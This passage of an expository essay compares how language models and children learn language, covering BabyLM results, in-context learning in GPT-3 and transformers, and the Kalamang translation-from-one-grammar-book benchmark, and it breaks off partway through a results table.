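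Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes through the training text give a network an advantage over an infant, who hears things once. The organizers had already argued that people go back over what they remember. Under Chollet's formula, the repeats would count only where the learner failed to absorb a sentence the first time, but nobody can measure that.

The organizers also had to decide how to count help from another model. If a stronger model writes text for the entrant's model, only the length of that text counts towards the word limit, even if the stronger model was trained on trillions of words. If the entrant's model is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next word, which is called distillation, everything the stronger model was trained on counts too. Such a sharp line is hard to justify, since text from a strong model also passes on some of what that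 model learned. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, took a third of its training text from collections outside the official corpus and another third from Cosmopedia, which a language model had written. On the other hand, parents have also learned a language before they talk to their children, and a child's total doesn't include what the parents have read.

### What a model learns from a child's budget

BabyLM's main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has a small error, as in "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people scored a little under 90%, and the majority vote of 20 people scored 96%.

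Models can learn this kind of grammar without trillions of words of training text. In 2023, ELC-BERT scored 85% with the 100-million-word budget and 80% with the 10-million-word one. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text, scored 84%. ELC-BERT also had the higher overall average in the competition, 0.74 to 0.71, but it scored lower on the language-understanding tasks, 78% to Llama 2's 84%. Llama 2 did those tasks from examples in its prompt, while ELC-BERT's developers fine-tuned it for each one.

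Warstadt and colleagues took the grammar scores to reflect real generalizations and expected human-level results within a few years. Progress since then has been slower than that. The best BLiMP score was 86% in 2023 and 86.1% in 2024. Under the ten-pass limit, scores are lower. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, compare versions of GPT-BERT from the 2025 competition with RecursiveGPT-Large, their own network, which applies the same block of weights 24 times in a row:

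| Test | GPT-BERT, 10 million words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | RecursiveGPT-Large, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 71.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| COMPS (which things have which properties) | 52.8 | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 49.5 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Entity Tracking (where things are after several moves) | 34.6 | 30.9 | 32.7 |

Guessing scores 50% on the first three tests. Part of the fall in grammar scores since 2024 probably comes from the type of model. These networks predict each word from the words before it, whereas ELC-BERT predicts missing words from the words on both sides, which helps on BLiMP.

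World knowledge scores are close to chance in every column. They were no better in 2024, before the limit on passes, when the best entry scored 58.4%. The Entity Tracking results are hard to interpret, and Gülbahar and colleagues distrust the test because GPT-BERT does worse on it when trained on ten times as much text.

Results for models trained on 10 million words were much the same in September 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten entries from the public leaderboard that scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 36% to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that read the literature and designed its own experiments. Its overall score was 42.25, which was 0.45 points higher than the best outside entry.

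The failure most relevant to the argument over pretraining is in learning from a prompt. In 2023 the organizers tried testing their baseline models on language-understanding tasks by giving them instructions or a few examples. The models often scored no better than chance, so the organizers switched to fine-tuning. In 2026 they still described in-context learning as hard to instil in models of this size and left it as an open problem. A ten-year-old who has heard perhaps 20 to 70 million words can learn a card game from a page of rules. A large model can too, but it seems to need far more words than a child hears to develop that ability, at least with present methods.

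### Syntax that children get right

BLiMP covers common constructions. Linguists who believe in innate grammar care more about rare ones, because they argue that children master rules for which they hear almost no evidence. Noam Chomsky's version of this argument is called the poverty of the stimulus. Language models are relevant to this argument because they apparently have no grammar built in.

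English questions are the standard example. To turn "the dog that can swim is barking" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A learner who has heard only simple sentences might instead learn the rule "move the first auxiliary verb", which would give "can the dog that swim is barking?" Children learn the rule based on sentence structure, but in the studies that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not learn it.

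Their review appeared in September 2026 and covers the best entries from three BabyLM competitions along with related studies. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any of the syntax tests. On PoSH-Bench, a test of constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Such models scored barely above chance on question formation, and training on 50 million words did not help. More generally, much of the networks' learning came from the first 10 million words, and the next 90 million mostly improved what they could already do.

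Another test checks which rule a network applies when its training examples fit two. The network learns to give "the big dog barked" one label and "a dog barked" the other. The labels could depend on whether the sentence contains an adjective or whether it contains "the", and new sentences show which rule the network learned. Most BabyLM entries relied on superficial cues, such as the word "the", rather than on grammar. Earlier work cited by Warstadt and colleagues found that networks like RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, needed more than a billion words of pretraining before they favoured grammatical rules overall. ELC-BERT is an exception, since it modestly favoured grammatical rules after many passes over 100 million words.

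This result makes it hard to classify pretraining as only prior knowledge or only experience. A tendency to generalize by grammar is a prior, by the usual definition, and it affects everything the network learns afterwards. But the network gets this tendency by reading a billion words, and a child shows similar preferences after hearing a small fraction of that.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, but that the models' failures don't prove innate grammar necessary either. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. Most of the networks in the review are small and of a few familiar types, and scoring models on sentence pairs is disputed because people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative.

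### Whether children hear better language

Children may need fewer words than models because the speech they hear is suited to their level. Parents use short sentences at first and longer ones as the child grows, and programmes that improve how caregivers talk also improve children's language.

*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024) tested this by training copies of GPT-2 from random weights on 29 million words of English conversations between children and caregivers. The conversations came from CHILDES, a public archive. One set of copies received them in order of the child's age, another in reverse order and a third in random order. To keep the order meaningful, the researchers split the text into five sections and trained the network on each section ten times before moving on to the next.

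The order made almost no difference. On Zorro, a grammar test with a vocabulary suited to child-directed speech, the copies scored 75.6% in age order, 77.6% in reverse and 76.9% at random, and repeated runs differed by more than a point. Shuffling the lines within each conversation made performance slightly worse.

The content of the children's conversations gave no advantage either. With ordinary training, GPT-2 scored 78.3% on Zorro after reading them and 78.2% after reading the same amount of Wikipedia, compared with 81.0% for film subtitles and 82.9% for the mixed BabyLM corpus. On a test of word meanings, it scored lowest after training on the conversations. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no consistent benefit in English, French or German, although an earlier study had reported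 one for English.

Feng and colleagues take their results to support the view that a child's learning algorithm is much more efficient than current training methods. The experiment makes it unlikely that child-directed text is better training material for all learners. It is weaker evidence about children, because GPT-2 may be unable to use an order that a child can use, and a transcript leaves out the pointing, the shared attention and the chance to answer back. The finding about age order also comes from GPT-2 alone, because RoBERTa barely learned anything when it was trained section by section. "Learning algorithm" here has to cover everything about the child except the words they hear, including whatever evolution contributed.

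### Sight and sound

A calculation by Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, appears to reverse the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes alone. A model that trains on $10^{13}$ tokens at 2 bytes each gets $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, about fifty times less. LeCun uses the calculation to argue that text provides too little information for human-level intelligence and that machines should learn from video. Others use it to deny that children learn from less data than models do.

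The answer depends on how much of that stream is new information. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on why brains and networks learn so differently, argues that the raw rate means nothing because most of the input is redundant and predictable. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen sees nearly the same picture every second. The essay notes that networks can represent an image with a few hundred or a thousand tokens.

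We can redo LeCun's calculation on that basis. Suppose a child takes in one new picture a second, worth 500 tokens. By age four, the child has taken in 29 billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of Llama 3's training text. At ten pictures a second, the total is still only a fiftieth. Both totals are far larger than the number of words the child has heard, so counting sight could greatly shrink the gap between child and model. It wouldn't reverse the gap unless each picture is worth far more than 500 tokens.

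Blind children are a better test than any estimate of bytes. By LeCun's count they miss nearly all the data, yet *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that they learn language largely without trouble. The essay adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, but do much worse on language tasks. The poor language results fit badly with the evidence on blind children and may have more to do with deafness. The evidence on blind children rules out the sheer volume of visual data as the explanation for language learning, but it doesn't rule out grounding in general, because a blind child still touches things, hears them and talks to people.

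In 2020, Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of non-linguistic input could make up for the difference between the 50 million words a child hears and the 130 billion a model reads. He recommended testing this with networks that learn from pictures as well as text. The difference has since grown almost a hundredfold.

In 2023, entrants to the BabyLM competition could add images, audio or music to their 100 million words, but few benefited much from doing so. No entry trained on images and text beat the organizers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. A separate track in 2025 let models learn by interacting with a teacher model, but none of its entries beat the best text-only ones. The organizers closed the image-and-text and interaction tracks in 2026, partly for lack of entrants, and allowed the same methods in the ordinary tracks. Warstadt and colleagues had already suspected that current networks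 are bad at combining different kinds of input. If so, the results are better evidence about the networks than about what children learn from seeing.

Children also choose what to attend to, and in theory a learner who picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. According to the essay, this probably doesn't explain much, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, the essayist spent weeks running Mario into the first pit of a video game to hear the sound effect.

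## GPT-3 and whether learning from a prompt counts as acquisition

If pretraining counts as prior knowledge, a comparison between a model's learning and a child's leaves out the trillions of extra words the model was trained on. But the model must then learn something after pretraining for there to be any learning to judge, and it acquires nothing from a prompt if the prompt only activates a skill already in its weights.

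OpenAI's GPT-3 made this a practical question. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 175 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, then tested it on dozens of tasks without changing its weights. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model separately for each task. With GPT-3, any instructions or examples for a task had to fit in the context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,600 words.

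### Two loops

Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops of learning. In the outer loop, pretraining slowly adjusts the weights, and the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which they call in-context learning, the model adapts to the task in its prompt. They call the two loops together meta-learning, or learning to learn.

Pretraining, the outer loop, doesn't have to be designed to teach a model to learn from a prompt, the inner loop. Ordinary text contains small repeated tasks, such as a list of words with their translations, and a model predicts the next item better if it works out the pattern. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that pretraining can be understood as a kind of meta-learning. Both loops count as acquisition if we start from the random weights, but only the inner loop does if we start from the trained weights.

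The GPT-3 tests came in three versions. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction in plain English and no examples. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot tests, or sometimes zero-shot tests, gave the fairest comparison with people, who often get a new task with a short explanation and a single example.

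### Few-shot scores and model size

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million weights. Average zero-shot scores across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this to mean that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger models' advantage did not come from more training data.

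The gap could also widen because larger models learn more in pretraining, and the same few examples may help them use more of it. GPT-3's scores on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, fit this explanation. It answered 14.4% correctly from an instruction alone and 41.5% with examples in the prompt. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. GPT-3 must have had most of those facts in its weights already, and the examples probably showed what kind of answer to give. On TriviaQA, whose style seems to have been closer to GPT-3's training data, examples raised the score only from 64.3% to 71.2%.

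Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognizing one learned in training. They listed uncertainty about which of these GPT-3 does among its limitations, and they expected the answer to vary by task. In their view, a model must learn to translate during pretraining, but it may well learn to unscramble words or use an invented word from scratch when prompted. They added that it isn't clear what humans learn from scratch either.

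In the same section, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" counts sample efficiency both ways, at test time and over pre-training. It says that GPT-3 had moved closer to human efficiency at test time but still saw "much more text during pre-training than a human sees" in a lifetime, citing Linzen. GPT-3 read about 230 billion words, roughly 2,300 times the high estimate for a 13-year-old. The paper treats this as a weakness to fix, so it does not accept that learning quickly from a prompt makes up for slow learning in pre-training.

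### Unscrambling words

To find tasks that GPT-3 was unlikely to have met, Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words in five ways and asked the model to restore them. For example, it had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". The table gives the percentage it got right:

| Distortion | Instruction only | One example | Few-shot (up to 100 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between the letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
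| Letters scrambled except the first two and last two | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Letters scrambled except the first and last | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Word reversed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The results in the first four rows look like learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do these tasks from an instruction alone and improved a lot with examples. Brown and colleagues concluded the same, but acknowledged that they could not be certain the tasks were absent from the training text. Some of the improvement may also have come from the examples clarifying a vague instruction.

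Reversing a word is the simplest of the five tasks for a person, but even the few-shot prompt did not help GPT-3 do it. GPT-3 processes text as tokens that usually span several letters, so it has to work out the spelling before rearranging the letters, but this is also true of the tasks it partly learned. Evidently, the examples could only teach GPT-3 tasks for which pretraining had already built the necessary operations.

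### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) make a mathematical case for recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents stick to a subject. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what sort of document it is reading, which they call the document's concept. They argue that it does the same with a prompt.

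In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. With a finite list of concepts, the prediction is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $c$ is a concept. Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model weights these by how probable the concept is given the prompt.

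Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining makes occupation ten times as likely as nationality to follow a name, and that each example in the prompt is 20 times as probable if the concept is nationality as if it is occupation. After one example the odds favour nationality by 2 to 1, and after two by 40 to 1. The model needs very few examples because it only has to choose between concepts it learned in pretraining.

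Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model's predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. This holds even though prompts look unlike pretraining text, where "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Their proof covers artificial documents with a simple statistical structure. It also assumes that the concept behind the prompt appeared in pretraining, so we can't use it to determine whether a model could learn a concept that didn't. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended the Bayesian account from toy settings to large language models.

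Picking one of 1,024 equally likely concepts still takes 10 bits of information, which the prompt has to provide. In Chollet's formula, a model that recognizes a concept this way has a large prior and a small amount of experience, and there is little left for it to work out. Recognition is therefore a kind of learning, but it gets a low score.

### Examples with the wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models use the answers in their examples at all. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, each with two methods of choosing an answer, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Each prompt normally had 16 examples. The researchers compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with randomly chosen labels, in which a positive review might be marked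 "negative".

Using random labels in the examples lowered scores only slightly, typically by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Scores stayed well above those without examples. Even when every label was wrong, three of the four combinations of model and task tested kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10 points.

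Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points in one of the two ways of using a model. Removing the pairing of texts with labels brought scores close to or below those without any examples. The examples therefore gave the models information about what the texts and possible answers looked like, while the connection between them came from pretraining.

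Min and colleagues conclude that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning a task means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, but that the models did learn them if it means adapting to the format and the range of answers to predict better.

The experiment is strong evidence about familiar tasks but much weaker evidence about what models can learn, because someone who already knows what a positive review is would probably also ignore a few senseless labels. Min and colleagues accept that artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels, and they found one financial dataset where random labels lowered a model's score by nearly 14 points. They also cite a later study in which systematically reversed labels substantially reduced classification scores.

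### Linear regression in a prompt

Numerical tasks can be designed so that a model cannot have stored the answers. Suppose a hidden rule multiplies two inputs by fixed amounts and adds the results. The prompt shows that the inputs (2, 1) give 8 and the inputs (1, 2) give 7, and the model must predict the output for (3, 1). Only the multipliers 3 and 2 fit both examples, so the answer is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. Finding the multipliers is called linear regression. With 20 inputs there are 20 unknown multipliers, so a learner needs 20 examples to determine them. If the outputs contain random errors, the standard method is least squares, which chooses the multipliers that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

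In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, to predict each output of a rule with 20 inputs from the examples before it in the prompt. The network had 9.5 million weights, which started at random values, and its training data contained no text. Each training prompt used a new random rule. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on further random rules.

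The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error after 20 examples.

The network can't have done this by recalling rules from training. It was trained on 32 million rules, and using the closest of these to each test rule would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 different rules, it did about as well, although the closest of those would give an error of 0.5. So it had to work out the multipliers from the prompt. Training gave it a method for doing so and the assumption that the rule is linear.

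### Gradient descent without changing the weights

How could a network with fixed weights fit a rule to data? One possible method is gradient descent, the same family of procedure that adjusts the weights in pretraining. Start with a guess for the multipliers $w$, measure the error on each example, and move $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the squared errors fastest:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

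Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and output of example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the small example above, with $\eta = 0.2$ and both multipliers starting at 0, the errors are 8 and 7, and one step moves the multipliers to 2.3 and 2.2. The prediction for (3, 1) becomes 9.1. A second step moves the multipliers to 2.57 and 2.38 and the prediction to 10.09, closer to the correct 11.

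The first prediction can also be calculated without ever writing down the multipliers. Starting from zero, it equals

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

Each example's output counts in proportion to how well its inputs match the query. The match between (2, 1) and (3, 1) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and the match between (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 5. So the prediction is 0.1 × (8 × 7 + 7 × 5) = 9.1, as before.

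Attention in a transformer does nearly the same thing. It compares the current token with each earlier one and adds up information from them, weighted by the match. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one layer of a simplified form of attention can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. They then trained such a layer on random regression problems. It performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, apart from differences that don't affect the result. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent.

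The second finding matters more than the proof because, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out, a transformer needs particular weights to carry out an algorithm, and training might never find them even if they exist.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm larger transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which also uses the change in the error's slope and so needs fewer steps. A transformer could also skip the steps, since *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that calculate the least-squares answer directly in a simple case. This dispute matters little to the question of acquisition, because all these methods fit a rule to data, and a statistician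 who ran one on a computer would readily say that the program had learned the multipliers.

It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. Von Oswald and colleagues expected it to explain only a limited part of a complex process. They trained their networks only on regression, whereas GPT-3 was trained on web pages and books.

### How varied pretraining has to be

Xie and colleagues assumed that the task in the prompt was among those in pretraining. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested what happens when it isn't. They pretrained transformers on lists of regression rules with 8 inputs, varied the length of the list, and tested each transformer on rules outside its list. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with random error in the outputs.

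They compared each network with two ideal learners. One has memorized the list $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ and assumes that the rule is on it. Its estimate is an average of the listed rules, each weighted by how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error. The other ideal learner uses ridge regression, a version of least squares that prefers small multipliers. It assumes that the rule could be any linear rule:

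$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the inputs of all the examples and $y$ their outputs.

With up to about 64 rules on the list, the networks behaved like the memorizer, doing very well on listed rules and badly on new ones. They got better at new rules as the list grew. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the effect of extra training on the same list changed. With fewer rules it moved the networks towards the memorizer, while with more it moved them towards ridge regression, and they solved new rules almost as well as possible.

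This is surprising because the training objective always favours memorizing. In the standard training run with 32,768 rules, each rule came up roughly 4,000 times. The network learned to handle new rules because it fell slightly short of the best possible score on the old ones. In Bayesian terms, its prior covered more rules than it had seen in training. Prior knowledge and experience are therefore not interchangeable, even when all of a learner's prior knowledge comes from experience.

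The exact number of rules has no wider significance, because larger networks needed more rules before they stopped memorizing, and a penalty on large weights reduced the number needed. The "fundamentally new" tasks in the paper are also all linear regression. The model had to learn only eight unknown numbers from the prompt, and everything else came from pretraining. A new card game would require learning much more from the prompt, unless it closely resembled games seen in pretraining.

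### Language models on unfamiliar material

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 a similar task. The prompt described machines that turn an input $x$ into an output $y$ and listed a few pairs for each machine. The model then predicted the next output. Its error fell with each additional pair, although the prompt did not mention that the rules were linear. On the first machine, it matched or slightly beat a standard Bayesian regression program. The program was a weak baseline because its default settings assumed slopes and intercepts near zero, while the real intercepts were near −100.

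Coda-Forno and colleagues gave GPT-3 prompts containing up to five machines, each of which turned inputs into outputs by a rule. GPT-3 initially predicted positive outputs that rose with the input, but the researchers had chosen rules that gave negative outputs that fell. After two machines, the model predicted falling outputs, and after three, its predictions had roughly the right intercept. The researchers call these predictions the model's priors, so by their usage even a few lines of a prompt count as prior knowledge for the next task.

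More recent models can also learn things from a prompt that pretraining cannot have taught them. Dou and colleagues tested models on invented and altered material. The models could do almost nothing without the context, so the prompt must have done more than trigger a known task. Claude Opus 5 also had some success with Ning and colleagues' puzzles when it had to find the rules itself. Translating a little-known language from a single grammar book is a larger test of the same kind.

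These experiments suggest that it depends on the task whether a prompt teaches a model something new or triggers a skill it already has. On a familiar task like judging reviews, the prompt mostly indicates which skill to use. On an invented task, it can supply facts, numbers and rules that the weights don't contain, though the model's ability to use them still comes from pretraining. Because prompts can add this information, it is reasonable to treat the trained weights as the starting point for measuring learning. A test with familiar tasks measures very little learning, whichever starting point one uses.

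### People and transformers on the same task

Human learners also need varied experience before they can learn well from context. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of small transformers the same kind of puzzle. In the main human version, seven pictures and seven digits alternated around a ring, with another picture in the centre. The correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from the ring picture that matched the central one. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they got feedback after every trial.

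Participants could succeed in training either by finding the three-step rule or by memorizing which digit belonged to each picture. The researchers showed one group of 30 people all the pictures equally often, and showed another group a few pictures much more often than the rest. Afterwards, everyone took one test with new pictures, which required the rule, and another with familiar pictures in an uninformative ring, which required memory. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy.

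| Training | People, new pictures | People, memory | Transformers, new pictures | Transformers, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% | about 100% | chance |
| A few pictures very common | 17.0% | 97.4% | about 10% | near 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched strategy at about the same degree of repetition, and the human result held in a second group of participants. With a balanced mix of repeated and varied examples, both kinds could learn the rule and also memorize the pictures.

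The order of training mattered only for people, who did better when varied examples came early. Feng and colleagues likewise found that GPT-2 did no better when it was trained on children's conversations in order of the children's age.

The study concerns which strategy learners adopt. It provides little evidence about how much data each learner needs, because the transformers started from random weights, while the adults had already seen clocks, counted round circles and solved puzzles. They learned from feedback how to use the ring, and then needed only a single new ring to work out the answer for a picture they had never seen. This resembles GPT-3's two loops, where the first few hundred words of a prompt serve the same purpose as the ring.

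A 2025 study by Russin, Pavlick and Frank also found that networks could develop in-context learning after long incremental practice. According to Neuroscience News' *Humans and AI Share Similar Learning Strategies*, people and networks both showed a trade-off between flexibility and retention, in which harder tasks strengthened memory and easier ones made learners more adaptable.

### Learning that ends with the conversation

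A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that works out how to play a card game in one conversation has to work it out again in the next. One could reasonably object that this isn't acquisition, because someone who has acquired a skill still has it the next day. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists the lack of continual learning among the severe disadvantages of language models compared with brains, although it also finds that, in narrow comparisons, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do.

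Forgetting something doesn't mean you never learned it. A person who learns a card game on holiday and forgets the rules by winter still learned the game. People also lose old skills by learning new ones. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues had people and networks learn one task, then a second, and then tested them on the first again. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second faster but did worse when they returned to the first. A language model with fixed weights avoids this problem because a new conversation can't damage what it already knew, though it also keeps nothing from that conversation.

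Conversations with later models can also be much longer. GPT-3's context window held about three pages of text, while some later models accept a million tokens, or roughly 770,000 words. That is enough space for the rules of a card game and a record of thousands of hands.

A program can also save notes in a file and put them into the next prompt. The models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* did something like this when they consulted earlier rounds of a game. A model that rereads the same text with the same weights can rebuild the same intermediate results, so saving the page of rules preserves everything the model gained from reading it.

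Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The two small models in *Alpha-Kitten* had the rules in every prompt but played poorly. A stronger model might write itself better advice, but it would still have to read and apply that advice each time.

Whether rereading adds to experience depends on what we include in the system. In the invented example with Chollet's formula, the page of rules supplied 20 of the 100 bits needed to play. If the system is the model alone, a hundred conversations that each begin with the page give it 2,000 bits of experience. If the system includes the file of notes, it keeps the 20 bits after the first reading, and the other 99 readings add nothing. We would have to make the same choice for a person with a notebook.

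*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compares the context window to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that holds recent associations, and the weights to the neocortex, which learns gradually from a lot of experience. In the theory behind this comparison, the hippocampus also helps train the neocortex, so some of what a person learned today becomes lasting knowledge. An ordinary language model doesn't transfer what it learns in context to its weights. This makes little difference for an evening of cards, but it matters far more for a job that takes a person two years to learn, because much of what the person knows by then was never written down.

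## Learning the Kalamang language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, and the web contains almost no text in it. A model that translates Kalamang when given a grammar book in its prompt must therefore have learned at least the words from that prompt. Researchers have tested both models and a person this way.

Tanzer and colleagues (2023) introduced a test of translation between Kalamang and English in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. Researchers usually call the test MTOB, for "Machine Translation from One Book". The translator, human or machine, gets a 500-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser, who co-authored the benchmark. The translator also gets a list of over 3,000 words with their meanings and about 400 pairs of sentences in the two languages. There are 50 test sentences in each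 direction. Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't translate much of it by guessing from a better-known language.

One of Visser's examples contains the clause "bal se sorat na", meaning "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* is "dog", *se* means roughly "already", *sor* is "fish", the ending *-at* marks the object, and the verb *na*, "consume", comes last.

### How the scoring works

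MTOB uses a measure called chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation letter by letter:

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of letter sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of letter sequences in the reference that also occur in the translation. Both are averages over sequence lengths from one to six letters, ignoring spaces. A translation that matches the reference exactly scores 100.

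A learner who knows the words in the example but forgets the object ending, writing "bal se sor na", scores about 63. One who remembers the ending but puts the verb before the object, as in English, scores about 52. In a sentence this short, a score in the fifties can mean that every word is right but the grammar is wrong, though the same score on a longer sentence could have many other causes.

### The human and the models

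The human learner was Tanzer. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the sentence pairs and the Internet for reference. The table compares the results with the best models of 2023, and with two models from 2025 whose scores Meta's *Llama 4* lists:

| Translator | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
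|---|---|---|
| Best models in 2023 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Tanzer | 57.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, half the book | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, full book | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, half the book | 42.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, full book | 39.7 | 36.3 |

The 2023 models worked from extracts because the whole book did not fit in their context windows. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read all of it, and in 2024 it scored 59.1 translating from English to Kalamang, slightly higher than Tanzer's score. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Shaw, Mee and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 58.2 with the grammar and sentence pairs. It scored 17.4 without any materials, so it had not already learned Kalamang in pretraining, although Visser's book was freely available online.

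In these results, the best models match Tanzer in one translation direction. The margin of error on GPT-4.1's score is about 3 points, so neither model's lead means much. More recent results, from 2026, are lower, but they come from far smaller models. The strongest models have improved a lot since GPT-4.1, so 59 is unlikely to be the limit.

Some people doubted Google's claim that Gemini had learned Kalamang about as well as a person. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. Google had asked Tanzer, who isn't fluent, to rate both the model's translations and Tanzer's own. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that this could bias the ratings. They also consider the test sentences short and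 easy, and note that Tanzer may have learned from them along the way.

### Explanations or examples

A grammar book contains explanations of how the language works and example sentences with translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. They scored the results with chrF++, which also compares whole words, so the figures below aren't comparable with those above.

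| What the model read | Words in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
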